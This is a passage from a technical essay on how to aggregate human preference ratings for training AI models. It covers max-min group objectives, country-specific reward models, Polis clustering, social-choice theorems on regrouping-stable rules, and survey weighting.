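The weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. Training alternates between two updates. The developer draws a rating, raises the weight of its group by a factor that grows with the loss, and rescales all the weights. The developer then adjusts the language model, taking a larger step if the group's weight is high. Groups that the model keeps getting wrong gain influence. (The paper shortens the method's name to GRPO, which more often stands for group relative policy optimisation, where a "group" is a set of sampled responses.)

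*MPO* (2025) similarly describes the max-min objective as a generalisation of training on a weighted sum of rewards. Both methods learn the weights during training, but someone has to specify the groups to be weighted.

If the model has to score D and H the same way for everyone, the group-robust version of the Bradley–Terry loss behaves much like the coin flip above. A gap of zero gives every group the same loss, and any other gap raises the loss for a group on one side or the other. The fitted gap for the fifteen raters is therefore zero whether they are grouped by country or by age, compared with −0.13 for the pooled fit.

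Ramesh and colleagues add the rater's group to the prompt, so the model can give different answers to groups with conflicting preferences. The group with the highest loss may then be the one whose preferences are hardest to learn, or one whose members disagree with each other. If a group splits 60 to 40, its average loss cannot fall below 0.67, whereas the loss for a group that splits 90 to 10 can reach 0.33. Training may therefore keep adding weight to the divided group after the model has learned all it can from it, and regrouping the raters would change which groups are divided.

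They tested a version with a squared loss on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved loss and accuracy for the worst-served group and narrowed the differences between groups. The second and fifth groups started out worst. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data, so weighting by group size would have helped the wrong countries. They acknowledge that the method offers little advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn, and that it can reduce average performance.

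### A reward model for each country

Max-min training needs a reward model for each group, and a small group may have too few ratings to train a good one. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, start from an existing "global" reward model and adjust it to one country at a time. Their method, SCPO, first discards most of the pairs on which the global model already agrees with the country's rater. It then weights the remaining pairs by

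$$W=\min\Big(e^{(r_{\text{glo}}(y^+)-r_{\text{glo}}(y^-))/\beta},\,1\Big)$$

where $y^+$ is the response that the rater chose. With $\beta=1$, a choice to which the global model gave a 40% chance has a weight of 0.67, and one to which it gave 10% has a weight of 0.11. The method learns mostly from mild disagreements, on the theory that strong ones are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views.

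The table shows how often three versions of a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project predicted the choices of new PRISM participants. The last column is for SCPO with tuned settings.

| Country | Global model | Trained on all the country's ratings | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 62.3% |
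| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 67.8% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 66.1% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |

SCPO beat ordinary training by an average of 1.3 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of up to 7 points comes from Mexico with the untuned settings. The larger and more recent Tülu 3 reward model gained much less. It scored 62.6% before training on country data, 62.9% after ordinary training, and 63.0% with the best version of SCPO, which used the weights without the filter.

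The choice of pairs seems to matter for the smaller model. In a separate test, training on the pairs that SCPO selected gave 63.7% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for random subsets of the same size. The weights matter too. Filtering without them reduced accuracy to 46.9%, presumably because a model trained only on disagreements learns to contradict the global model even where the country agrees with it.

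The results for single countries are uncertain. Oh and colleagues included countries with more than 20 participants and reserved 15% of participants for testing, so the smallest test sets may contain only three or four people. A choice that conflicts with the global model may also reflect one person's taste rather than their country.

### Rules between the average and the minimum

Developers do not have to choose between the average group and the worst one. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed a family of rules for combining rewards, with a setting $\alpha$ that moves between the extremes:

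$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_N)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

If two groups give a response rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, the combined reward is 0.5 as $\alpha$ approaches zero, 0.33 at $\alpha=-5$ and 0.67 at $\alpha=5$. It approaches the lower reward, 0.2, when $\alpha$ is very large and negative, and the higher reward, 0.8, when $\alpha$ is very large and positive.

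Two studies compared rules for combining groups' rewards in federated training, in which each group keeps its data private and sends only rewards to a central server. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) treated countries as groups and tested the average, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly. They concluded that the adaptive rule was the fairest.

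Their table gives weaker support for that conclusion. The adaptive rule switches to the plain average whenever a fairness index reaches 0.9, where 1 means that all groups receive equal rewards. The index was already 0.97 before this stage of training when measured by cosine similarity, one of the main measures. The adaptive rule would then have been the plain average almost throughout, which would explain why the two score almost the same when cosine similarity is the reward.

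*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), a follow-up, raised the threshold to 0.99 and tested three small language models. When the groups were countries, the adaptive rule gave all three models the highest average score and the highest score for the worst-served group. With Google's Gemma 2, these were 0.861 and 0.843 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so even the worst-served country was close to the average. Results were more mixed with American demographic groups. For one model, the minimum rule had a higher average than the adaptive rule (0.823 against 0.780).

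The minimum rule often produced a lower minimum than the other rules, partly because it takes the lowest reward separately for each question, whereas the final score averages each group's rewards over all questions and then takes the lowest average. Training may also have stopped short of the best solution.

The adaptive weights also depend on how people are divided into groups. With the paper's settings, two groups with past scores of 0.8 and 0.7 get weights of 27% and 73%. Splitting the better-served group into two identical halves raises its combined weight to 42%, although nobody's preferences have changed. The American groups also overlap. Both studies use a model's predictions of survey answers as "preferences", which may make groups look more uniform than they are.

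### Multiplying approval across opinion clusters

Polis, an online platform for public consultation, finds groups in the votes themselves. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on those of others. Polis places the participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and divides them into clusters with an algorithm called k-means. It then scores each statement by multiplying its approval across the clusters:

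$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, estimates each probability by adding 1 to the number of agree votes and 2 to the total votes, then dividing the first by the second. This prevents a handful of early votes from producing a score of zero or one. A statement with 90% approval in each of two clusters scores 0.81, while one with 100% and 50% scores 0.50. A cluster's size does not affect its influence.

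In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used this score to write principles for a language model. They recruited 1,002 American adults, who cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation. Polis found two clusters, which the paper's chart puts at 708 and 386 people, although these add up to more than the 1,002 recruited. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They then trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

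The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the one trained on a company's principles in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well in language and mathematics. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The experiment compares the two sets of principles, so it doesn't show what multiplying across clusters contributed. It may have contributed little, because most statements had wide support. For the median statement, the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing was 75 percentage points.

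With more divisive statements, the number of clusters could determine which ones are included. For example, the second of two clusters might consist of two equal halves that a finer analysis would separate.

| | Cluster 1 | First half of cluster 2 | Second half of cluster 2 | Score with two clusters | Score with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement P | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.7225 | **0.614** |
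| Statement Q | 95% | 95% | 59% | **0.7315** | 0.532 |

With two clusters, Q ranks above P and would pass the cut-off, while P would narrowly miss it. With three clusters, P ranks first. Both scores fall, as they do for max-min, because a cluster's approval is at least as high as that of its less favourable half, and multiplying by the other half's approval can only reduce the result further.

Polis chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette coefficient, according to the Computational Democracy Project. The coefficient compares how close participants are to their own cluster and to the next nearest one. The result isn't always clear. Gopinadh and colleagues built exactly three tastes into their data, but the silhouette on which they based their choice of three clusters was only 0.199, where 1 would mean perfect separation.

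The order in which votes arrive can also affect the groups in a conversation. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) explains that Polis starts each update from the groups it found in the previous one, so the same final votes could produce different groups. The study recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone for 112 conversations. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* page acknowledges that there is no one "right way" to detect groups.

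*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective constitution is still a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority only if the minority has its own cluster. If 5% of participants, all in the smaller cluster, reject a statement that everyone else accepts, approval in that cluster and the overall score both fall to about 86%, which is still well above the cut-off. If the same dissenters had formed a third cluster, the score would have been close to zero.

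### Approval from each side

The same question arises when people define the groups by hand. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes that an answer on a controversial topic should have "maximum equal approval". A developer would survey people on each side and ask whether the answer fairly includes their perspective. The best answer has the highest level of approval that all sides can reach at once. This is close to a max-min rule, but approval here concerns fair representation, so people can approve of an answer without agreeing with all of it.

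The definition depends on which groups count as sides. Suppose four equally large groups disagree on a question about farm subsidies, and a survey shows the following approval for two answers.

| | Left, urban | Left, rural | Right, urban | Right, rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Answer 2 | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Which answer is more neutral depends on how the sides are defined. If they are left and right, answer 1 is more neutral, with 70% approval from both, while answer 2 has 80% from the left and 50% from the right. If they are town and country, answer 2 is more neutral, with 65% approval from both, while answer 1 has 90% from the town and 50% from the country.

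An answer can also satisfy every listed group and still fail people who belong to two of them. Kearns and co-authors call this fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). Suppose a model satisfies 90% of young men and older women but only 10% of young women and older men, and these four subgroups are the same size. Its approval is then 50% among men, women, the young and the old, so a max-min objective that lists only those four groups would show no difference between them.

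Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Three countries and three age bands make nine cells, and a developer could form 511 groups by combining one or more of them. Kearns and co-authors prove that finding a badly treated subgroup is as hard as finding a rule that predicts slightly better than chance, a standard problem in machine learning. The two problems are related because a system treats a subgroup differently if membership in it helps to predict whom the system turns down.

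The problem is hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often work. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the procedure as a game between a learner and an auditor. The learner trains the most accurate system it can under the fairness constraints found so far, the auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest violation, and they repeat these steps until the system is close to the best fair solution. The survey adds that, in later tests, common fairness methods often treated each listed group equally but still produced substantial violations where the groups overlap.

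### Groups with moral or legal standing

Defenders of group-based objectives can reply that most of these ways of grouping raters are irrelevant. Discrimination law in many countries protects people by race, sex, religion or disability, and nobody has a comparable claim based on being born on an odd or even date. A developer might group raters by religion because earlier models' outputs insulted believers. Another grouping would give a different training target, but that is no more troubling than a different law giving a different verdict. Lee, Rogers and Soifer defended well-chosen maps on similar grounds.

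This reply handles random or opportunistic groupings well, but it usually leaves more than one possible partition. Many legal systems protect people by both age and national origin, and grouping the fifteen raters by one or the other gives opposite answers under max-min. A legal category also doesn't settle how many age bands or ethnic groups to use, and finer divisions lower the max-min score. Oh and colleagues also warn that treating countries as units can hide the minorities inside them, and an objective that raises a country's average may not help those minorities.

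Which groups should have a say also depends on the subject. In a consultation on a peace agreement between two peoples, the groups are the two sides of the conflict, and requiring approval from both is easy to defend. Religious groups have an obvious claim to be heard on how a model describes their beliefs, but a much weaker claim to a separate say on whether it should use bullet points.

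## Which aggregation rules give the same result under any grouping

A developer who cannot defend one grouping of raters over another could choose a rule that gives the same result under any grouping. One such rule is to pool all the ratings in a single step. But developers sometimes have to work in two steps, for instance when each group keeps its ratings private or when a dataset stores only one label per panel. Economists who study gerrymandering have worked out which two-step rules always give the same result as the single step.

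### The requirement

Let $F$ be a rule that turns any list of ratings into one result. The developer divides $n$ raters into $K$ groups and applies $F$ to the $n_g$ raters in each group $g$, which gives a group result $m_g$. The developer then replaces every member's rating with the group's result and applies $F$ again. The rule is regrouping-stable if, for every partition,

$$F(x_1,\dots,x_n)=F(\underbrace{m_1,\dots,m_1}_{n_1},\;\dots,\;\underbrace{m_K,\dots,m_K}_{n_K})$$

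Chambers (2007), in *Consistent representative democracy*, called this property representative consistency and studied it together with unanimity and anonymity. Unanimity requires that if everyone gives the same rating, that rating is the result, and anonymity requires that the result not depend on who gave which rating.

Under majority rule, the result can depend on the grouping even though each group's result counts once per member. Suppose three raters prefer A and two prefer B. If two of A's supporters form one group and the third joins B's supporters in another, the first group chooses A and the second chooses B, so B wins by three votes to two.

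Majority rule fails because a group's verdict does not record the size of its majority. Suppose ten raters form one group, and five others, who all choose B, form another. Whether six or nine of the ten choose A, the second step receives the same ten votes for A and five for B. But a vote of all fifteen would give B by 9 to 6 if six of the ten chose A, and A by 9 to 6 if nine did, so no rule for the second step could match the full vote in both cases.

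### Why a short list of verdicts leads to vetoes

Chambers proved that if there are finitely many possible results, every rule that is unanimous, anonymous and regrouping-stable lets each rater veto certain results. The proof is short when there are only two responses, A and B. If two raters disagree, the rule has to return one of the responses, say B. Now suppose two raters choose A and one chooses B. Grouping the rater who chose B with one who chose A gives B, which replaces both their votes, so the votes become A, B, B. Grouping the remaining A with one of the Bs gives B again, so all three votes are now for B. The same steps work for one supporter of B among a thousand raters, so a single rater can always block A.

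If a rule can return a third result, the veto can be more balanced. For example, the rule could return A if every rater chooses A, B if every rater chooses B, and a neutral response otherwise. This rule gives the same result under any grouping, but a large and varied pool of raters would almost always get the neutral response.

Chambers's companion paper, *An axiomatic theory of political representation* (2005), allows infinitely many results. Suppose every rater chooses response A or B, and each response has at least one supporter. The paper proves that a unanimous, anonymous and regrouping-stable rule then either gives the same result however many raters chose each response, as a veto does, or gives a different result for every possible share of raters choosing A.

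Suppose grouping doesn't affect a rule's result, and the rule gives the same result, R, when 4 of 10 raters choose A and when 6 of 10 do. It must then give R for every split short of unanimity. If five more raters all choose A and the original ten are grouped first, the second step combines ten copies of R with five votes for A in both cases. So 9 of 15 (60%) and 11 of 15 (73%) must give the same result, and since 60% gives R, 73% must too. Repeating the argument extends R to 88%, then to 98%, and eventually to shares arbitrarily close to 100%. Adding raters who choose B extends it downwards in the same way, and mixing groups that give R fills in the shares between.

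If a rule's result depends on the size of a majority, the developer therefore needs each group's exact share, or something from which to calculate it.

### Averaging on a transformed scale

Ordinary averages pass this test, and so does a larger family. Take a continuous function $f$ that always rises or always falls. Transform every rating by $f$, average the transformed ratings, and transform the average back:

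$$M(x_1,\dots,x_n)=f^{-1}\Big(\frac{f(x_1)+\dots+f(x_n)}{n}\Big)$$

Mathematicians call this a quasi-arithmetic mean. With $f(x)=x$ it is the ordinary average, and with $f(x)=\log x$ it is the geometric mean.

The proof of stability takes one line. By definition, $f(m_g)$ is the average of $f(x_i)$ within group $g$, so $n_g f(m_g)$ is the group's total. Adding the groups gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{g} n_g\,f(m_g)=\frac1n\sum_{g}\sum_{i\in g}f(x_i)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(x_i)$$

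The result no longer depends on the groups, and transforming back gives the mean of all the ratings. For example, the geometric mean of the ratings 1, 4 and 16 is 4.

| Groups | Group results | Each result counted once per member | Each result counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 4} and {16} | 2 and 16 | **4** | 5.7 |
| {1, 16} and {4} | 4 and 4 | **4** | 4 |
| {4, 16} and {1} | 8 and 1 | **4** | 2.8 |

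No other rules of this kind exist, provided that raising any one rating always raises the result. Kolmogorov and Nagumo proved this independently in 1930, according to *Entropy and Diversity* (2020). Their theorem also assumed that the rule was continuous, meaning that tiny changes in the ratings never make the result jump. Kiss and Shulman (2026) showed in *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity* that continuity follows from the theorem's other assumptions.

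The median is not in the family, although analysts often prefer it to the average because outliers affect it less. The median of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 is 3. If the raters who gave 1, 8 and 9 form one group and the other two form a second, the group medians are 8 and 2.5. Counting each group's median once per rater then gives an overall median of 8.

Chambers describes a stable alternative for ratings between 0 and 1. It treats ratings below 1/4 as 1/4 and ratings above 3/4 as 3/4, then averages them. If all the ratings are below 1/4, it picks the highest, and if all are above 3/4, it picks the lowest. This limits the influence of outliers, but it isn't a quasi-arithmetic mean, because raising a rating from 0.8 to 0.9 may not change the result.

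### The same function at both steps

In the earlier example with groups of 35% and 65%, averaging the groups' fitted scores gave a different target from the pooled fit because the steps used different functions.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry score to one group's choices is a quasi-arithmetic mean in which $f$ is the logistic function $\sigma$. A single choice of D counts as an infinitely large gap, which $\sigma$ converts to 1, and a choice of H becomes 0. The fitted gaps were $+4.60$ and $-1.39$. Using $\sigma$ again to combine the groups converts these gaps to win shares of 99% and 20%, whose weighted average is 47.65%. That share corresponds to a gap of $-0.09$, the same as the pooled fit. Averaging the gaps directly uses $f(x)=x$ instead of $\sigma$ and gives $+0.71$.

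Averaging gaps would also be regrouping-stable if the developer started from each rater's own gap and averaged at both steps. If everyone in the smaller group had a gap of $+4.60$ and everyone in the larger one had a gap of $-1.39$, then under any grouping, averaging gaps would give $+0.71$ and averaging win shares would give $-0.09$. A developer can't use stability to decide which of these targets is better. Estimating individual gaps also requires many choices from each person.

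Several rules from earlier sections mix functions in the same way.

| Rule | Within groups | Between groups | Regrouping-stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of shares, weighted by headcount | Average | Average | Yes |
| Average of fitted scores, weighted by headcount | Average of win shares | Average of scores | No |
| Max-min by group | Average | Minimum | No |
| Polis's score for statements | Average approval | Product | No |
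| Minimum over individual raters | Minimum | Minimum | Yes |

Park and colleagues propose a family of rules in which a parameter $\alpha$ sets where the result falls between the lowest reward, the average and the highest. Each rule is a quasi-arithmetic mean with $f(r)=e^{\alpha r}$, so it gives the same result under any grouping if the developer applies it to individual raters, keeps $\alpha$ the same at both steps and weights groups by headcount.

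### Applying the cut-off last

Developers often need a definite winner, and a cut-off at 50% provides one. Applying it once, after combining the groups, keeps the result stable. Among the fifteen raters who chose between a direct answer (D) and a hedged one (H), D's shares were 3/5, 3/5 and 1/5 by country, and 5/5, 1/5 and 1/5 by age. Both sets average 7/15, so H wins either way. The two groupings give different results only if the developer applies the cut-off inside each group first.

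Groups can keep individual ratings private without making the result depend on the grouping. For each pair of responses, a group needs to send the developer only the number of members who chose each one. The developer adds up these counts and fits a single reward model to the totals. Alternatively, each group can send the gradient of its loss (the direction in which the shared model should change), because gradients add up in the same way.

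Chambers also shows how close a stable rule can come to giving each group its own winner. The result is now a probability of choosing D, and $f$ maps almost the whole probability scale to a narrow range. In one version, probabilities between 1% and 99% become numbers between 0.49 and 0.50. Applied to the fifteen raters by country, this rule gives D a probability of 99.2% in the first two countries and 0.4% in the third. Although two of these three results strongly favor D, combining them by the same rule gives D only about a 1% chance, exactly the same as applying the rule to all fifteen raters at once.

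The decimal places preserve the shares of 3/5 and 1/5. If someone rounds 99.2% to 100% and 0.4% to zero, D wins with a probability of about 99%. Chambers therefore warns against reading the theorem as evidence that majority rule is nearly immune to gerrymandering.

With three or more responses, even this option is ruled out by the natural requirement that a response's final share never fall when every rater gives it at least as much support as before. Chambers cites a theorem that the only unanimous and anonymous rule meeting this requirement is the plain average of shares. Aybas, Celebi and Dutt (2026) similarly conclude in *Misrepresentation in District-Based Elections* that, within a class of district-based voting systems, only proportional representation is gerrymander-proof.

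### When every group has one vote

All of these results count each group once per member. Bervoets and Merlin (2010), in *Gerrymander-proof Representative Democracies*, studied two-step elections in which the second step sees each district's winner but not its size. Their model is more flexible in other ways, since districts may use different voting rules, and the numbers of voters and districts are fixed. (Chambers requires a rule to work for any number of voters.)

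They assumed that a district always elects a candidate whom all its voters support. Any gerrymander-proof system must then either elect the same candidate whatever the votes, or let any single voter overturn an otherwise unanimous election. With two candidates, the only such systems are constant rules and rules that require unanimity.

If the assumption covers only districts with one voter, parity rules also become possible. Under one of these, D wins a group if an odd number of its members choose D, and wins overall if an odd number of groups choose D. Among the fifteen raters, D has an odd number of supporters in every country and every age group, so D wins all three groups, and the overall vote, under either division. If one rater changed their mind about D, D would lose under either division. Parity would be a poor basis for training a model, but its result doesn't depend on the grouping,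 because a total is odd only when an odd number of its parts are odd.

Bervoets and Merlin allow districts of any size, including a single voter, which gives whoever draws the districts a lot of freedom. They report that the result for two candidates still holds when every district has exactly two voters, and they conjecture that other restrictions would not change their conclusions.

Their theorems don't cover averages, because each district must elect one of the candidates. But averages can also change with the grouping when groups of unequal size have equal weight. If one rater gives 1 and two give 0, the average is 1/3. If the two zeros form one group and the 1 forms another, the average of the two group averages is 1/2.

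### Rankings of several responses

Averages can give the same result under any grouping because every group reports numbers on a shared scale. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (Mori, 2026) examines the case where each group must instead report the same kind of preference as an individual, such as a ranking with ties allowed.

Mori adds two conditions to anonymity and stability. If everyone prefers one response to another, the rule must rank the preferred response higher, and it must not favour any response by name. No rule meets all four conditions when there are four or more responses, though the proof assumes an unlimited supply of potential raters. With two responses, the only rule that meets them returns a tie unless everyone has the same preference.

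Chambers avoided the earlier impossibility by allowing infinitely many results, but Mori shows that recording how strongly people prefer each response is not enough to avoid it. If different people's strengths of preference have no common unit, the impossibility already begins at three responses.

Under relative utilitarianism, the result can depend on how raters are grouped. This rule rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, then adds them up. Suppose one rater likes X most and Y least, another is indifferent between all responses, and a third has the first rater's preferences in reverse. Aggregating all three at once produces a tie. If the first two form a group, their combined preference favours X. The rule rescales that preference to run from 0 to 1 and counts it twice, once for each member. X then beats Y by two to one, as if the indifferent rater had agreed with the first.

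If the group had instead reported its average utilities without rescaling them, its preference for X would have been half as strong and the tie would have remained. So if a developer trains a reward model for each group and rescales the models' outputs to the same range before averaging them, the training target depends on the grouping.

The same distinction applies to Borda counts. They are averages of win rates, so they add up correctly across any groups if each group reports its counts. Borda is unstable if the groups report only their rankings, and Mori uses this case as an example.

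Dropping any one of the other conditions allows a stable rule, but an unattractive one. Without anonymity, the developer could put the raters in a fixed order and always follow the highest-placed rater present. Without equal treatment of responses, the developer could order all possible rankings by priority and pick the highest-priority ranking that any rater holds. Without respect for unanimous preferences, the rule could declare every response tied.

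### A weaker condition for groups that agree

A weaker condition applies only when groups produce the same result. If two groups each produce the ranking A, B, C, then combining their ratings should produce it too. Social choice theorists call this consistency or separability. Every regrouping-stable rule that respects unanimity meets this condition, because the second step combines only copies of one ranking. Majority rule meets it without being regrouping-stable. A response with a majority in each of two groups has a majority in their union, but the result can still change with the grouping when groups disagree.

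In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested this condition on rules for learning a linear reward model, which scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. Such a model can't produce every ranking, so each rule has to choose among the rankings the model can produce.

Two of the rules, linear Kemeny and leximax plurality, are separable. Linear Kemeny picks the available ranking that contradicts the fewest of the raters' pairwise preferences. When two datasets are combined, the number of preferences a ranking contradicts is the sum of the numbers it contradicts in each, so a ranking that is best for both datasets is also best for the combined one. Leximax plurality fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that the model can put there and picks the one with the most first-place votes.

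The Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, is not separable. In an example with seven candidates, $a$ wins five contests and $b$ wins four in one group, while $a$ wins six and $b$ wins five in another. In the combined data, $b$ wins all six of its contests and $a$ wins five. A developer who keeps only majority labels, and so uses this rule, could find that two groups agree on the best response but the combined data favours a different one.

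Ge and colleagues also designed a version of Copeland that always respects unanimous preferences and follows the majority ranking whenever the model can represent it, but this version is not separable either. Linear Kemeny is separable, but it can contradict a preference that every rater shares. When Ge and colleagues modified it to forbid such contradictions, it lost separability. If everyone in one group prefers response 1 to response 2, the modified rule must rank them in that order. After the group merges with people who disagree, the preference is no longer unanimous, so the rule can reverse the ranking.

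The usual Bradley–Terry fit can also violate the condition, even when the scores are unrestricted. In one example, raters again compare X and Y only with Z.

| | X beats Z | Y beats Z | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 85 of 100 | 9 of 10 | Y, X, Z |
| Group two | 6 of 10 | 70 of 100 | Y, X, Z |
| Both groups | 91 of 110 (83%) | 79 of 110 (72%) | **X, Y, Z** |

Regrouping these 220 choices would not change the pooled fit. But a developer who checked each group separately would find that both ranked Y first, then train a model on all the choices that ranks X first. This reversal can't happen if the groups have identical *scores*, because scores that minimise both groups' losses also minimise the sum. It also can't happen if everyone compares every pair equally often, because the ranking then follows the Borda count.

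Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, similarly found that fitted models of this general type fail some consistency conditions and do not always follow the majority. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) cites a related theorem by Conitzer and Sandholm that a voting rule cannot be a maximum-likelihood estimate of the correct outcome from independent votes if it violates consistency. The example above does not contradict this theorem, because the Bradley–Terry fit is a maximum-likelihood estimate of the scores, and the ranking is only derived from those scores afterwards.

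A rule that ignores groups can still have other flaws. Ge and colleagues proved that a linear Bradley–Terry fit can overrule a majority of raters, or all of them, even when each rater provides a complete ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) relaxes the linear model to examine what must be given up to rule out both failures.

### What stability costs

Suppose 900 of 1,000 raters approve of a response and 100 reject it. The 100 might all belong to one small religion, or they might have nothing in common. An anonymous rule that is stable under every grouping must treat both cases the same, because the list of ratings is the same. Max-min and Polis's score can distinguish between them, but only by using groups, so a developer can't protect a small group in this way and also get the same result under every grouping.

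Stable rules can still protect individuals who fare badly if the developer chooses an $f$ that makes low ratings count for more. Suppose response P gives 90 raters a satisfaction of 0.9 and the other 10 a satisfaction of 0.1, while response Q gives all 100 a satisfaction of 0.8.

| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response P | **0.82** | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
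| Response Q | 0.80 | **0.80** | **0.80** | **0.80** |

All four rules give the same result under any grouping, and all but the ordinary average prefer Q. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) places them in a single family, the power means, with the minimum as a limiting case. The closer a rule is to the minimum, the more one careless or malicious rater can change the result.

This kind of protection needs more information than most preference datasets contain. If each rater chooses between two responses, every rating is 0 or 1, and any quasi-arithmetic mean that can handle zeros rises with the share of raters who chose the response, so the choice of $f$ doesn't affect which response wins. Graded ratings make a difference only if one person's 0.1 means much the same as another's. Bradley–Terry scores don't meet this condition because they have no natural zero. *Aggregation functions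 for decision making* reports that on scales where both the zero and the unit are arbitrary, the ordinary average is the only quasi-arithmetic mean whose results remain meaningful.

A developer who wants to protect a particular group can instead give each of its members extra weight. The proof above still holds when total weights replace headcounts, so later regrouping does not change the target as long as each rater keeps the same weight. This gives up anonymity, and the developer still has to decide who belongs to the protected group.

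## Weighting, testing and avoiding groups in practice

Survey researchers rarely get a sample that matches the population they are studying, so they often count some respondents more heavily than others. A developer who knows raters' ages or education can weight their ratings in the same way.

### Weighting raters to match a population

Suppose 900 raters compare responses A and B. Two-thirds of them are under 40, but only half of the people the developer wants to serve are. Post-stratification corrects the mismatch in three steps. The developer divides the raters into cells, in this case by age, and finds the share in each cell who prefer A. A census or large survey then supplies each cell's share of the population. Finally, the developer averages the cells' results, using population numbers in place of numbers of raters. Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression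 Modeling*, writes the estimate as

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat\theta_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

where $N_j$ is the number of people in cell $j$ of the population and $\hat\theta_j$ is the result for that cell.

| | Share of population | Raters | Prefer A | Weight per rater | Weighted votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 600 | 240 (40%) | 0.75 | 180 |
| 40 and over | 50% | 300 | 192 (64%) | 1.5 | 288 |
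| Total | | 900 | 432 (**48%**) | | 468 (**52%**) |

Each rater's weight is their cell's share of the population divided by that cell's share of the raters. Weighting raises support for A from 48% to 52%, so the target changes from B to A.

Weighting keeps one kind of composition effect from changing the target. If the developer recruits another 300 people under 40 with the same mix of views, the unweighted share for A falls to 46%, but the weighted share stays at 52%. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because it now relies heavily on the 300 older raters. The 900 weighted raters give about as much precision as 800 equally weighted ones.

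### Partial pooling for small cells

The number of cells grows quickly as a developer adds characteristics. *Multilevel regression with poststratification for the national level Viber/Street poll* (2020), which covers the presidential election in Belarus, combined sex, age, education, region and type of area into 700 cells. Many cells in a table of that size contain few people or none, and their raw averages are mostly noise.

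Partial pooling pulls each cell's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls hardest where there are fewest raters. In its simplest form, the estimate for a cell with $n_j$ raters is

$$\tilde\theta_j=\frac{n_j}{n_j+k}\,\hat\theta_j+\frac{k}{n_j+k}\,\hat\theta,\qquad k=\frac{\text{variance within cells}}{\text{variance between cells}}$$

If raters split evenly overall, the variance of a single choice is about 0.25. If the true shares in different cells typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, the variance between cells is 0.01, so $k$ is 25. The estimated share preferring A is then 58% both in a cell where all five raters prefer A and in a cell where 60 of 100 do.

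Pollsters usually do this with a regression, in which the estimate for a small cell draws on similar cells as well as on the overall average. *Know your population and know your model* (2019) gives the example of a researcher estimating maths anxiety among all the students at a university. The researcher builds a table of the student population by characteristics such as gender and subject, fits a multilevel model to the sample, predicts the average for every row, and weights the predictions by the number of students in each row. An ordinary regression with every interaction would reproduce the raw cell averages, so *Inference from Non-Random Samples Using Bayesian Machine Learning* (2021) treats unstable small cells as a problem of model complexity. HUMAINE's rankings used a model of this kind, along with census weights.

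Partial pooling can also erase a real difference. If the five raters belong to a small religious community that really is unanimous, 58% is a bad estimate, and a max-min objective that used it would do almost nothing to protect the community's preference.

### What the weights assume

Weighting requires knowing the population shares, which is harder for combinations of characteristics than for each one separately. Gelman describes a New York survey whose benchmark included about 2,000 city residents a year. That was enough to estimate the share of white women, but not the share of white women who were aged 30 to 45, married and without a high school education. The usual remedy is to match the totals for each characteristic separately and hope that the shares for combinations are roughly correct.

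The cells also have to account for whatever makes raters' preferences differ. Weighting by age does not correct for a pool with too many programmers, unless programmers' preferences differ from other people's only because of their age.

The hardest assumption to check in post-stratification is that the raters in a cell are a random sample of the people in it. Older people who do paid tasks online, for example, may differ from other older people. Suppose 64% of the older raters prefer A but only 50% of all older people do. Then 45% of the population prefers A, so the unweighted result of 48% correctly favours B, while the weighted result of 52% wrongly favours A. Weighting made the target worse because it gave more influence to the cell whose raters were less representative.

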